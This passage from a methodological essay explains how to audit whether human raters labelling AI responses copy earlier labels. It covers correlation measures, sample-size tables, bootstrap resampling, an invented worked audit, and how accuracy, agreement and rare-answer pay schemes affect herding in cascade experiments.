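The error is therefore 0.10 with 100 items and 0.02 with 2,500. The rule also works for lopsided labels if C(t) is small. When raters mark only 5% of responses unsafe, the "unsafe" group is small, but the shares also vary less, and the two effects cancel. The estimate is more fragile, though, because only about 39 of 784 items would have "unsafe" as the first label, and a few unusual items could change the result.

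With a blind arm, the auditor calculates the excess by subtracting the blind arm's C(t) from the C(t) of the arm where raters see earlier labels. Both values have errors. If the two arms use separate items, the error of the excess is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about √(2/N) with N items in each arm.

### How many items an audit needs

An audit should be large enough to have a good chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

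n per group = [ 1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.960 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a 10-point effect, with shares of 55% and 45%, n is 392, so an audit with a randomised first label needs 784 items, half showing A and half showing B. A blind arm doubles the variance, so a design that uses one needs about 1,570 items per arm.

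| Effect to detect | Randomised first label: items | Blind arm: items per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 6,280 |
| 0.10 | 784 | 1,570 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 390 |
| 0.30 | 86 | 170 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. An auditor who expected raters to copy 30% of the time might use 86 items, but would then have only about a 15% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

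The randomised design may require more labelling than the table shows, since it uses only items on which two blind raters disagreed. If blind raters agree on 75% of items, finding 784 contested ones takes about 3,140 items with two blind labels each. However, the same behaviour produces a larger effect on contested items. At 75% agreement, C_blind is 0.5, and an excess of 0.10 in the blind-arm design corresponds to an effect of 0.20 on contested items. Detecting that effect takes 194 contested items, which can be found by labelling about 780 items twice blind.

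An auditor can save labels in the blind-arm design by giving the blind rater the same items as the chain, because each item's first label then serves both comparisons. With three labels on each of 1,570 items, this takes 4,710 labels, while two separate sets of 1,570 items with two labels each would take 6,280. Using the same items usually reduces the error as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that comparing two AI models on the same questions is more powerful than comparing their averages.

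A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect. With 1,570 items per arm, the 95% interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero is still consistent with an effect of about 0.07. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side takes about 3,100 items per arm. The auditor should decide before looking at the data how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

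A chain of five raters allows four tests, one for each rater after the first, and running more tests makes a false positive more likely. The simplest precaution is to choose the second rater's result as the main one in advance. Another is Holm's procedure, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies to all the comparisons a user runs. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next smallest below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails.

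### Why the published error bars are too small

Mori and colleagues give the limit value for the hardest quiz questions as 0.297(2), or 0.297 ± 0.002. Those questions had 38 chains, so a single C(t) has an error of about 1/√38, or 0.16. It is implausible that 38 chains could determine the limit to within 0.002.

They estimate c from τ(t)/t, the average of C(t) along the chain. They assume that the errors at different positions are independent, in which case averaging 60 values with errors of 0.16 would reduce the error to about 0.02. But the same 38 chains supply every value. If the questions that began with a right answer happened to include a few extra chains with a right final majority, C(t) would be too high at the twentieth, fortieth and sixtieth person, and averaging wouldn't remove the error.

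As a rough calculation, suppose the chains in this group ended at either 85% or 15% right answers, and the first answer shifted the odds enough to make c about 0.3. The average along the chain would then have a sampling error of about 0.10, 50 times the published figure. A fair 95% interval for c would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. The first answer probably had a lasting effect on the hardest questions, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

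The figure of 0.002 comes from fitting a curve to τ(t)/t by least squares. Each point of τ(t)/t averages nearly the same values of C(t) as the point before it, so the points form a smooth line and the fitted curve passes close to all of them. The error from the fit measures only that closeness, and not how far the whole line would move if the experimenters had asked another set of 38 questions.

Hino and colleagues also ran a smaller urn experiment, in which 33 students produced 33 chains at each of three clue accuracies. C(t) seemed to fluctuate around 0.2 at all three accuracies. With 33 chains, the standard error of a single C(t) is about 0.17, so most of those points were little more than one standard error from zero.

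### Resampling whole items and whole raters

An auditor can avoid assuming independence by resampling the data, a method known as the bootstrap.

1. Draw items at random from the audit, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labels on each item together, including any blind ones.
3. Recalculate the excess correlation at every position, and any average across positions.
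4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval to report.

Because each chain is resampled as a unit, the intervals account for the use of the same items at every position. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

This still treats different items as unrelated, which is wrong if the same people label many of them. In the main urn experiment, each student who worked with clues of 5/9 answered 100 of the 200 questions, so one student who always followed the majority would have affected half the chains. Labelling teams have the same problem when a few raters label most of the items.

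Pandita and colleagues measured how much this can matter by simulating comparisons of two AI models with real human ratings, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters had all graded for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they used the same sample of raters for every conversation. In another dataset, raters had labelled social media comments in batches of 20. Accounting for those batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on the same measure from 500 to 2,500. Tests for herding face the same statistical problem as these model comparisons.

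*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) proposes resampling items and raters separately. Each label's weight is then the number of times its item was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn, so a label whose item came up twice and whose rater came up three times counts six times. In Owen's example of Netflix film ratings, resampling single ratings as if they were unrelated understates the variance that comes from differences between customers by a factor of about 646. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) gives a similar warning about any quantity that depends mainly on the rater, which may well include the tendency to follow other people.

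Owen's method, by contrast, somewhat overestimates the error. The overestimate is small when every item has many labels and every rater has labelled many items. Items with two to five labels don't meet that condition, and in the worst case the estimated error is about 1.7 times too large. Owen's correction is to calculate the variance both ways and subtract twice the naive variance from the larger one. The result can occasionally be negative, in which case it is safer to keep the wider interval.

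Varying who goes first also helps. In the smaller urn experiment, Hino and colleagues rotated the order so that each student would answer one question first, another second, and so on through all 33 positions. The students' habits therefore couldn't explain a difference between early and late positions. The rotation caused what they call a "traffic jam" on the server, and they finished only half of the planned questions. A labelling platform that rotates its raters should let them work on other items while they wait for an earlier label.

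### The previous item can sway the next label

A rater's previous item can also influence their next label, even if they see nobody else's choices. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether a crowd worker's answer to one item predicted their answer to the next, after controlling for the experts' answer to that next item.

On two tasks with two possible answers, including one that asked which of two events happened first, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next. Among workers who didn't give the same answer every time, choosing one answer reduced the odds of choosing it again by about 40%. On an item that would otherwise split evenly, a worker would have a 44% chance of repeating their previous answer and a 56% chance of switching. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers may expect the two answers to alternate, or may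 judge each item by contrast with the one before.

When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, the effect went the other way, and a poor translation lowered the score of the next one. Among reliable workers the effect was small and faded as they worked through a set of 100 sentences. But averaging the scores of more workers didn't remove it, because they all saw the sentences in the same order. Sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poor one when a single worker's scores were used, and 0.12 higher when the scores of 15 workers were averaged.

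If all raters in an audit see the items in the same order, that order shifts their labels for a given item in the same direction, so the labels are correlated even if no rater sees another's. The order effects in the event task are large enough to raise C(t) by as much as about 0.02, which is small next to a 10-point effect. This increase cancels out if both arms use the same order, but it becomes part of the excess correlation if the ordinary chains follow a fixed queue while the blind raters get a shuffled one.

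Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a separate random order, so that order effects become ordinary noise instead of a bias the workers share. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) used this method. One annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts, but no other annotator had seen the texts in the same order.

### When the labels decide how long the chain gets

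The formulas above assume that the auditor fixes the length of each chain in advance, but many pipelines collect more labels only when the early ones disagree. In *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's earlier preference dataset, three people rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more rated it if the first three ratings differed by more than two points (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Responses had an average of 3.41 raters, so about one in five received the extra ratings.

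A rule like this can create a pattern that looks like fading herding. Suppose blind raters choose between A and B, the share who prefer A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and an item gets two more labels only if the first three aren't unanimous. C(t) is then 0.33 for the second and third raters but only 0.07 for the fourth and fifth. The later raters see only items that split the first three. The share who prefer A varies less among these items, so the first label is less useful for predicting the later ones.

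Adding a blind arm under the same rule doesn't solve the problem. If seeing earlier labels makes the first three raters agree more often, fewer items reach a fourth rater in the visible arm, and those that do are a different selection from those in the blind arm. The auditor should either analyse only the labels that every item receives or collect the full number of labels for a random sample of items, regardless of agreement. The auditor also needs the labels from before filtering, which removed about half of all annotations in this dataset.

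In newer quality-control systems, chain length depends on the labels at every step. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe software that decides after each judgement whether to accept the current label, ask someone to inspect it, collect a new label, send the item to an arbitrator or give up on it. They show that when raters share a bias, repeated inspections may be unable to distinguish a right label from a wrong one that the bias favours, while collecting a new label sometimes can.

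Inspectors have to see the current label, but people providing a new label don't. The software might show it to them anyway. An auditor of such a system should therefore analyse inspections and new labels separately, and record which request produced each judgement.

### An invented audit, worked through

Suppose a developer normally shows the second rater the first rater's label. For an audit, the software takes 4,000 new items and hides the first label on a random half of them. Each rater gets the items in a separate random order, and every item receives a second label. First raters choose A on exactly half the items in each arm.

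| First label | Items per arm | Second rater chose A, first label hidden | Second rater chose A, first label visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 760 (76%) |
| B | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 240 (24%) |
| C(1) | | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The raw figure of 0.52 would suggest strong herding, but 0.32 of it appears even when second raters can't see the first label. The excess correlation is 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20. The standard errors are

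hidden: √( 0.66 × 0.34/1,000 + 0.34 × 0.66/1,000 ) = 0.021

visible: √( 0.76 × 0.24/1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76/1,000 ) = 0.019

excess: √( 0.021² + 0.019² ) = about 0.03

The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 0.14 to 0.26, so chance is not a credible explanation. If second raters either copy the first label or judge alone, they copy it about 29% of the time (the excess of 0.20 divided by 0.68, the share of the variation that the items don't explain). Raters agree on 76% of items when the second rater sees the first label, and on 66% when the label is hidden. A quality team without a blind arm would see only the 76% and might take it as a sign of good training.

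The error could be larger if only a few second raters did the labelling. Suppose 20 of them labelled 100 visible items each, and the effect's strength had a standard deviation of 0.10 across raters. That variation adds an error of 0.10/√20, or 0.022, which brings the total to about 0.036 and widens the interval to between 0.13 and 0.27. With 200 raters labelling 10 items each, the total would stay close to 0.03.

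Suppose the visible chains continue to five raters, and each later rater copies one randomly chosen earlier label 29% of the time. The expected excess for the second to fifth raters is 0.20, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08, and it would approach zero in a very long chain. But a chain whose excess levels off at 0.05 could produce 0.20, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09. Telling the two apart at the fifth rater would take more than 130,000 items per arm.

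| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Excess clearly above zero for the second rater, as in the invented audit | Showing labels changes later ones, so they are not independent. Whether a long chain would correct itself remains open. |
| Excess near zero at every position, with a narrow interval | Any average effect is smaller than the upper end of the interval. Some kinds of item could still be affected. |
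| Excess near zero, with a wide interval | Nothing yet. The audit needs more items or more raters. |
| No excess for the second rater, but a clear excess for the third | Raters may follow others once two labels agree, as in the simple cascade. |
| Excess falls from the second rater to the fifth | The first label's influence weakens within the chain. It could still level off above zero. |
| Excess stays the same from the second rater to the fifth | The first label sways later raters about equally, perhaps because the screen shows only that label. This is not an estimate of c. |
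| Later raters show an excess with a blind arm, but none with two chains or a randomised first label | Raters follow the majority and so exaggerate differences between items. There is no sign that an unlucky first label decides the outcome. |
| C(t) is high in both arms, with no excess | The items differ, or the raters share training or an item order. Hiding labels would not reduce the correlation. |
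| Excess clearly below zero | Raters may be reacting against earlier labels. The auditor should first check the coding and any rule that adds labels after disagreement. |
| Excess stays above zero in many chains of well over 15 raters | The first label may have a lasting effect, though very slow fading can look the same. |

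## When raters are paid differently

C(t) measures how closely later labels follow the first one, but not why raters follow it. A second rater may choose A because they think the first rater probably noticed something, because matching labels earn a bonus, or because agreeing is quicker than reading two long responses. The label is the same in each case. Pay changes both how often and why raters follow one another, so the same people labeling the same items could produce a large excess correlation under one pay scheme and none under another.

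### One task, three kinds of pay

*Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) kept the task the same and changed the pay. People took turns in a random order. Each got a private clue about which of two states a random draw had selected, then announced a guess that everyone could hear. The chains had ten people and the clues were right about two times in three, according to *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007), which reviewed a dozen experiments of this type.

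When people earned money for guessing right, cascades formed, as they had in an earlier experiment by Anderson and Holt. Cascades became much rarer when the reward depended on whether the majority of guesses was right. In the third version, people earned more for matching the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades formed again. Hung and Plott modelled this version on proceedings where people have an incentive to make their reports match those of others. A labelling platform that scores raters by their agreement creates the same incentive.

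Cascades therefore appeared both when people tried to be right and when they tried to match, and you can't tell from the choices alone which they were doing. With a large enough bonus for matching, Carol would follow Ann and Bob even if she were sure they were wrong.

An auditor could try to separate these motives by asking raters how likely they think A is to be the better response. Drehmann and colleagues asked a similar question after each choice in their experiment. Among people paid only for being right, the choice agreed with the stated probability 84% of the time in the main version. If raters were choosing labels to earn a bonus for matching, they would more often choose the response they considered worse. Some might adjust the stated probability to fit the label they had just given, so this check would probably understate the effect of the bonus.

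### Pay for being right

If raters are paid only for correct labels, following others increases their expected earnings only when the others' labels are more reliable than their own judgment. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, summarise two meta-studies of cascade experiments, which found that most people follow others only when they can expect to earn more than slightly extra by doing so, compared with trusting their own clue.

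March and Ziegelmeyer also found the opposite mistake in their own experiments. Participants saw the guesses of up to seven people whose clues were right two times in three, then made a private guess and earned money if it was right. Some participants had much better clues, which were right six times in seven. They should always have trusted these clues, because a run of identical guesses never reflected more than about two people's clues, and the other guesses were copies. Two of the weaker clues together give odds of 4 to 1, while one better clue gives odds of 6 to 1. Yet when the guesses against their clue outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average participant with a better clue followed the majority. These participants would have earned more without seeing the guesses.

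People whose clues were right only 12 times in 21 followed others' guesses too rarely. When a single guess contradicted their own clue, the average participant followed the guess only slightly more often than the clue, although the incentive to follow it was 1.75 times as strong as the incentive not to.

When raters are paid for accuracy, a high C(t) is therefore weak evidence that the earlier labels were worth following, since raters may have mistaken copied labels for independent opinions. The average can also hide large differences between people. March and Ziegelmeyer's participants split almost equally into successful learners, conformists who followed others too much, and dissenters who relied too much on their own clues.

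A labelling company can pay for accuracy only on items with known answers, and showing raters earlier labels distorts this measure. If the first raters are right on 85% of these items, someone who copies them also scores 85%. If the company pays a bonus for reaching 80%, the copier would earn it without reading the items, while a careful rater who works alone and gets 75% right would not.

Hiding the earlier label on these items doesn't solve the problem, because raters could then tell which items were tests. It is better to include items with known answers that an earlier rater really got wrong, and score them separately. A rater who copies the earlier labels gets all of them wrong. This method doesn't cover the many preference items that have no right answer.

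### Pay for a correct majority

Suppose five raters label an item in turn, each with a clue that is right two times in three, and all of them earn a bonus if the majority is right. Carol is third again, with two labels for A on the screen and a clue that favours B. If her pay depended on her own label, she should choose A, which is right with probability 2/3.

With the group bonus, her label matters only if the last two raters both choose B. The other four labels then cancel out, two against two, so her own clue is the only useful evidence and she should choose B. The same argument applies at every position if the other raters follow their own clues, and C(t) is then zero on items that are alike. This plausibly explains why Hung and Plott saw so few cascades under majority pay.

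Having every rater follow their own clue helps the group little when the chain is short. With five raters, the majority is then right 79% of the time, compared with 77% in the simple cascade. With eleven raters, the figures are 88% and 80%.

A modest group bonus on top of individual pay won't make Carol choose B, because that choice raises the group's chance of a correct majority by 7 percentage points but lowers her own chance of being right by 33. The group bonus would have to be more than 4.5 times the individual one to change her choice. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades, Revisited* (2012), a blog post about a similar puzzle, also concludes that the third person still copies when the reward is split evenly between individual and group success.

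Real groups don't always follow the theory. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared mock juries that voted one member at a time with juries that voted simultaneously. Jurors were generally more likely to vote guilty when they voted in sequence, under both majority and unanimity rules and regardless of their own clue. Wrong convictions were extremely rare, and all came from sequential votes. So a shared verdict doesn't guarantee independent votes.

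Even if an audit under majority pay finds a C(t) of zero, the labels could still be worthless, because labels from coin tosses are perfectly independent. A rater's label decides the majority only when the other four raters split evenly, which happens about 30% of the time. Reading carefully instead of tossing a coin therefore raises a rater's chance of the group bonus by about 5 points, compared with 17 points for an individual bonus, so group pay gives raters less reason to read.

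### Pay for matching other raters

Agreement pay means any pay, bonus or continued work that depends on matching other raters. Suppose a rater's honest label would match the visible label 65% of the time, and each match earns five cents. Honest work earns 3.25 cents per item on average, while copying earns five cents every time and saves the effort of reading. The rater therefore does better by copying, even when certain the visible label is wrong.

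The incentive to copy is just as strong if the bonus depends on matching the final majority of five labels. A third rater who sees two labels for A can settle the majority by adding another, so copying is certain to earn the bonus. The second rater can foresee that copying the first label will lead the third rater to copy it too. The first label therefore becomes the majority whatever it is, and the first rater has no financial reason to read the responses either. If everyone behaves this way, C(t) is 1 at every position and each item gets five identical labels, all given without reading the responses.

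Many schemes would reward both matching and being right. Let a be the bonus for matching, b the bonus for being right, and r the rater's confidence that the majority is wrong. If that majority is sure to stand, copying earns a + (1 − r)b on average and dissenting earns rb, so copying pays better when

a > (2r − 1)b

A rater who is 80% sure the majority is wrong still earns more on average by copying it if the matching bonus is more than 60% of the accuracy bonus. In Hung and Plott's version, matching paid more than being right, so copying a secure majority paid better however confident the rater was.

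Drehmann and colleagues ran versions of an internet experiment with weaker and stronger rewards for matching other people's choices. More than 2,400 people took part in these versions, most of them in chains of 20. Each person chose between two investments, A and B, after seeing the earlier choices and a private tip that was right 60% of the time. A succeeded in 55% of cases. The right choice earned 10 lottery tickets, and in some versions people also gained or lost tickets for each person who had made the same choice.

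| Tickets for each matching choice | Chains | Correlation of early lead with final majority, after 2 people | After 5 people | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 9.8 |
| Gain 0.4, anyone in the chain | 12 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8.6 |
| Gain 1, anyone in the chain | 6 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| Gain 0.4, later people only | 26 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 9.6 |
| Lose 0.4, earlier people only | 26 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 10.4 |

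A run is a series of identical choices, so fewer runs mean more stable chains. When each match earned one ticket, people could earn up to 19 tickets by matching everyone else and only 10 by being right. Under this scheme, the majority after two people predicted the final majority very well, but that result comes from only six chains. The correlation differs from C(t) because it uses the lead after several people instead of the first choice, and the early choices count towards the final majority.

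Rewards for matching later people had a weaker effect. The final splits in these chains did not differ significantly from those with no matching reward, and Drehmann and colleagues conclude that people mostly ignored what later people would do. The higher correlation after five people, 0.71 against 0.23, fits that conclusion less well. If raters also mostly ignore later raters, a bonus for matching the final majority will affect them mainly through the labels they can already see.

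Paying people to match others can also produce a C(t) near zero, because they can settle on an obvious default. In this experiment, the obvious default was A, which was more likely to succeed. Of the 18 chains in which people earned tickets for matching anyone, ten roughly fitted a pattern in which everyone copied the first person, and seven of those ten fitted "everyone chooses A" equally well. A labelling team might similarly settle on "safe" or on the longer response. The first label would then hardly ever vary, and the rare exceptions wouldn't predict later labels. C(t) would be near zero, or impossible to calculate if there were no exceptions, even though the labels would carry no information about the items.

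Raters' independence may also depend on whether they hope for a reward or fear a penalty. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) studied people whose choices others could punish or reward. In theory, possible punishment gives people a reason to conform and possible reward gives them a reason to stand out. Their laboratory experiment confirmed both predictions across factual judgements, preferences about art and a task related to creativity. Disqualifying raters who disagree too often could therefore make them follow earlier labels more than offering a prize for excellent judgement would. This is still a guess for labelling work, where a formula usually evaluates raters instead of other people.

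Dvorak and colleagues also found a way to avoid collecting a blind label on each item. They used a person's uninfluenced choices to predict what that person would have chosen in other cases without social influence. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z, so a different choice after seeing other people's choices suggests influence. The prediction is only as reliable as the person is consistent, and the retests of AI preferences suggest that consistency is limited.

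### Scoring raters against their peers

Since many preference items have no right answer, a company may score raters by comparing their labels with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites several proposals of this kind, including schemes by Miller and colleagues (2005) and by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013). If the score only counts matches, raters who always say "safe" match each other perfectly. One remedy is to subtract the rate at which the same raters' labels match on unrelated items, so that always saying "safe" earns nothing.

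The remedy relies on an independence assumption. It treats agreement beyond the chance level as evidence that both raters examined the item, which is reasonable only if neither could learn the other's label in another way. For two raters who choose A equally often, the average score is

match rate on the same item − match rate on different items = 2m(1 − m) × C(1)

where m is the share of labels for A. The scheme therefore pays raters in proportion to C(1). If A and B are equally common and blind raters have a C(1) of 0.32, as in the invented audit, they score 0.16. A rater who copies the visible label scores 0.50, about three times as much.

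Scoring the rater against a hidden blind rater removes the guaranteed match, but a rater can still earn as much or more by copying. Suppose again that A has an item share of 70% on half the items and 30% on the rest. An honest label matches the hidden label 58% of the time. Copying one earlier blind label gives the same match rate without any reading, and copying the majority of three raises it to 61%. The rater being scored must therefore also be blind to earlier labels.

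Paying raters for agreement can change what they report even when they can't see any labels. On these items, a rater who reports the response most people would prefer, instead of their own preference, matches the hidden label 70% of the time. If every rater could identify the popular response and reported it, all blind labels on an item would agree, and C_blind would rise from 0.16 to 1 without any copying. Showing earlier labels could not raise the correlation further, so an audit would find an excess correlation of zero even though the data no longer included the minority's preferences.

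Xiaohongshu's 90% agreement target may create a mild incentive of this kind. Its two annotators work blind, so they can't copy each other, but the target could encourage each to predict the other's label. A developer may want this for safety grades based on detailed written rules, but it is more of a problem when people may legitimately prefer different responses.

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking how consistently annotators agree with themselves, which avoids penalising someone for an unusual but stable preference. But a rater who sees the same earlier label both times and copies it will look perfectly consistent, so these checks also need blind labels.

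The paper then asks how to turn such checks into pay. It models an annotator who chooses how carefully to work, with care being costly, and a company that can check only n labels. Under a binary contract, the annotator earns a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with measured quality. Either way, the company does worse than it would if it could observe quality directly, and the shortfall shrinks as it checks more labels:

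binary contract: shortfall proportional to 1/√(n log n)

linear contract: shortfall proportional to 1/n

Going from 100 to 400 checked labels cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size with a linear contract, but only to about 44% with a binary one. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than the linear one. However, inattentive annotators in the paper's model choose at random, which is unrealistic when they can see an earlier label. If copying raises measured quality, annotators with a linear contract earn more for each additional label they copy.

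### Pay for rare answers

Paying more for unpopular answers should discourage copying. In the third round of the Hokkaido quiz, the payoff for a correct answer shrank as more people chose it. Mori and colleagues set it, in yen, at

payoff for an option = t / (number of earlier people who chose it + 1)

for the t-th person. If 44 of the first 59 people had chosen A and 15 had chosen B, the next person could earn 1.33 yen if A was right or 3.75 yen if B was right, instead of the fixed two yen of the earlier rounds.

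Someone who doesn't know the answer can avoid the risk by copying in proportion to popularity. Suppose three-quarters of people have chosen A, so that A pays about 4/3 yen if it is right and B pays about four if it is right. Choosing A three-quarters of the time and B the rest earns an average of one yen whether A is right (3/4 × 4/3) or B is right (1/4 × 4). This is the max-min strategy in the paper's title, which makes the average payoff in the worst case as high as possible.

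As a group, the students came close to it. Near an even split, a 10-point increase in an option's share made students who didn't know the answer about 10 points more likely to choose it, compared with about 20 under the fixed payoff. Once more than three-quarters of people had chosen an option, copying levelled off at about 75%, apparently because some students preferred to gamble on an unpopular answer that paid more than four yen.

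At a slope of 1, people copy earlier answers in exact proportion, and a chain has only one possible ending. If everyone who knows the answer gives it, the chain eventually corrects itself unless nobody knows. The students' response was slightly steeper than this in places, which can let wrong majorities last. Mori and colleagues estimated that this became possible once 95.7% of people didn't know the answer, up from 86.0% under the fixed payoff. A second experiment with 104 other students gave estimates of 96.7% and 86.5%. The estimates depend on the response near an even split, where the data are noisy, and the researchers conclude only that the threshold rose.

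The number of wrong majorities changed much less. In the main analysis, 25 of the 167 chains ended with a wrong majority under the fixed payoff, compared with 22 under the shrinking payoff. In the second experiment, the number fell from 26 to 18 of 177. The combined rate fell from 14.8% to 11.6%, a drop small enough to be chance if one treats the rounds as separate samples. On the hardest questions, the number barely changed (from 18 to 17 of 38 chains in the main analysis, and from 16 to 15 of 43 in the second experiment). About 97% of people didn't know the answers to those questions, so even the higher threshold did little to prevent wrong majorities.

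The shrinking payoff mainly made majorities smaller. In the first experiment, the number of chains with fewer than 15% right answers fell from 38 to 7 of 240, but the number with at least 95% right answers also fell, from 69 to 13. On most of the easier questions, students who didn't know the answer were right less often than under the fixed payoff. A developer who paid more for rare labels might therefore get fewer badly wrong items but more errors on the easy ones.

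Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the change to pay alone. The same students answered under the fixed payoff first and the shrinking payoff last, so practice or attachment to their earlier answers may have affected the result. Under the shrinking payoff, they also saw what each option would pay instead of the totals, so they could tell how answers were split but not how many people had answered.

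The boundary also makes C(t) hard to interpret. Suppose 97.5% of people don't know the answer, as on the hardest questions in the first experiment, and they all use the max-min strategy from the start. With no earlier answers, they toss a coin. After one answer, they copy it with probability 2/3. C(t) then falls from 0.33 for the second person to 0.30 for the sixtieth and 0.24 after a million, and its limit is zero. The sixtieth person's value is almost the same as the 0.297 that Mori and colleagues estimated as the permanent effect on hard questions under the fixed payoff. The shape of the curve doesn't help either, because ξ(t)/t approaches 0.573 in this case and 0.577 when the effect is permanent. Near a slope of 1, an auditor can't tell very slow fading from no fading in any chain of realistic length.

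Paying for rare answers can also make C(t) misleadingly low. Suppose an auditor randomises the first label on contested items, and 30% of second raters copy it while another 30% deliberately choose the opposite. The estimated effect is zero, even though the visible label determined 60% of the second labels. If each rater has labelled about 100 items, the auditor can estimate the effect separately for each person, which would reveal consistent copiers and contrarians but not people who sometimes copy and sometimes choose the opposite.

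The spread of final shares can also show whether people reacted to earlier choices. If 20 people each toss a coin, they split exactly ten to ten 18% of the time. In one version of the internet experiment, people lost tickets for matching earlier choices and gained tickets for matching later ones, and 61% of the 18 chains split exactly evenly. People must have been reacting to earlier choices to balance them so well. In such chains, an early lead predicts little about the final majority, or predicts its opposite, so an auditor who suspects contrarian labelling should check whether final shares vary less across chains than they would if labels were independent.

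### Flat pay and the cost of disagreeing

A flat fee per task offers no direct reward for agreeing with earlier labels or for being right, so its effect depends on how much work each choice takes. If a rater earns 20 cents an item and must explain any disagreement, agreeing might take 40 seconds and disagreeing 60. The rater would then earn $18 an hour by always agreeing, 50% more than the $12 an hour from always disagreeing.

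*Bias in the Loop* tested both extra work and extra pay. Its 2,784 participants earned a flat £1.95 for checking the ten emissions tables. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong. This group made fewer corrections than the others. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Extra work can therefore make people follow suggestions more without lowering accuracy, so a quality team that only tracks accuracy wouldn't notice.

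Half the participants could also earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to their accuracy or to how often they accepted wrong suggested figures. It was worth only 7.5 pence to the average participant, about 4% of the fee, and many may have thought it out of reach. The researchers also suggest that people may already have been doing their best on a hard task. Some earlier studies of performance pay in crowd work found that it increased engagement, while others found no effect. The experiment didn't test how raters would respond to a bonus that everyone could earn on every item, or to labels from colleagues.

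Flat pay also leaves room for careless work, which can look exactly like deference. The model in *How Humans Help LLMs* treats a careless label as a coin toss. Suppose raters are careless on 20% of items and toss a coin if they see no earlier label, but copy the earlier label if they see one. On the other 80% they judge entirely for themselves, and two careful labels agree 75% of the time, which means a C(1) of 0.5. With labels hidden, the correlation is

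0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

because both raters must be careful for the item to connect their labels. With labels visible, the careless copies add 0.20, for a total of 0.52. These are exactly the results of the invented audit, which seemed to show raters copying 29% of the time out of deference or habit. Here, no rater who actually read an item followed anyone.

Hiding the labels would reduce the correlation to 0.32 in either case. But if carelessness is the cause, one label in five would still be a random guess, so the developer would have removed the dependence without fixing the bad work. Timing records could help distinguish the two causes, since raters who copy without reading should finish those items unusually fast, unlike raters who read both responses and then defer to a colleague.

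### Testing pay and visibility together

To measure how pay affects whether raters follow earlier labels, an auditor can randomly assign each rater to one pay scheme and show earlier labels on a random half of that rater's items. The auditor then compares the excess correlation under each scheme. Keeping each rater on one scheme avoids the order problem in the quiz, where everyone experienced the fixed payoff first.

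Comparing two pay schemes takes a larger audit because it combines the errors from four arms instead of two. Detecting a 10-point difference between the schemes' excess correlations with 80% power takes about 3,140 items per arm, or roughly 12,500 in total. With a randomised first label, it takes about 1,570 contested items per scheme. Both figures assume enough raters that no individual's habits dominate, which matters more here because pay varies between raters and not just between items.

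Even an audit of a single pay scheme should keep raters' normal pay and any approval threshold that affects whether they get more work. If the company suspends its agreement bonus during the audit, a finding of small excess correlation applies only to labels collected without the bonus. Adding a special accuracy prize could be equally misleading.

The same limit applies to the published effect sizes. Neither the participants in the experiment by Burghardt and colleagues nor the Hokkaido students could lose work for disagreeing, so their results don't predict what raters would do under that threat. A C(t) value holds only for the pay scheme in place when the auditor measured it, so a company that changes its bonus rules needs to measure it again.

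## When raters are instructed or shown things differently

A reviewer whose job is to correct mistakes should keep most of the labels they see, because most labels are right. C(1) will then be high even if the reviewer reads every response carefully. In a pipeline that counts the second label as a separate opinion, an equally high C(1) would be a bad sign. How to interpret a correlation therefore depends on how raters were instructed to use earlier labels.

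| Instruction | What a high C(t) means | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for yourself, although earlier labels are visible | Herding, once the auditor subtracts the blind correlation | Excess correlation |
| Check this label and change it only if it is wrong | Very little, since most labels should stay | How many errors the reviewer fixes and how many right labels they spoil |
| Reach agreement with the other rater | Nothing, since the two final labels always match | The labels from before the discussion, and which of them won |
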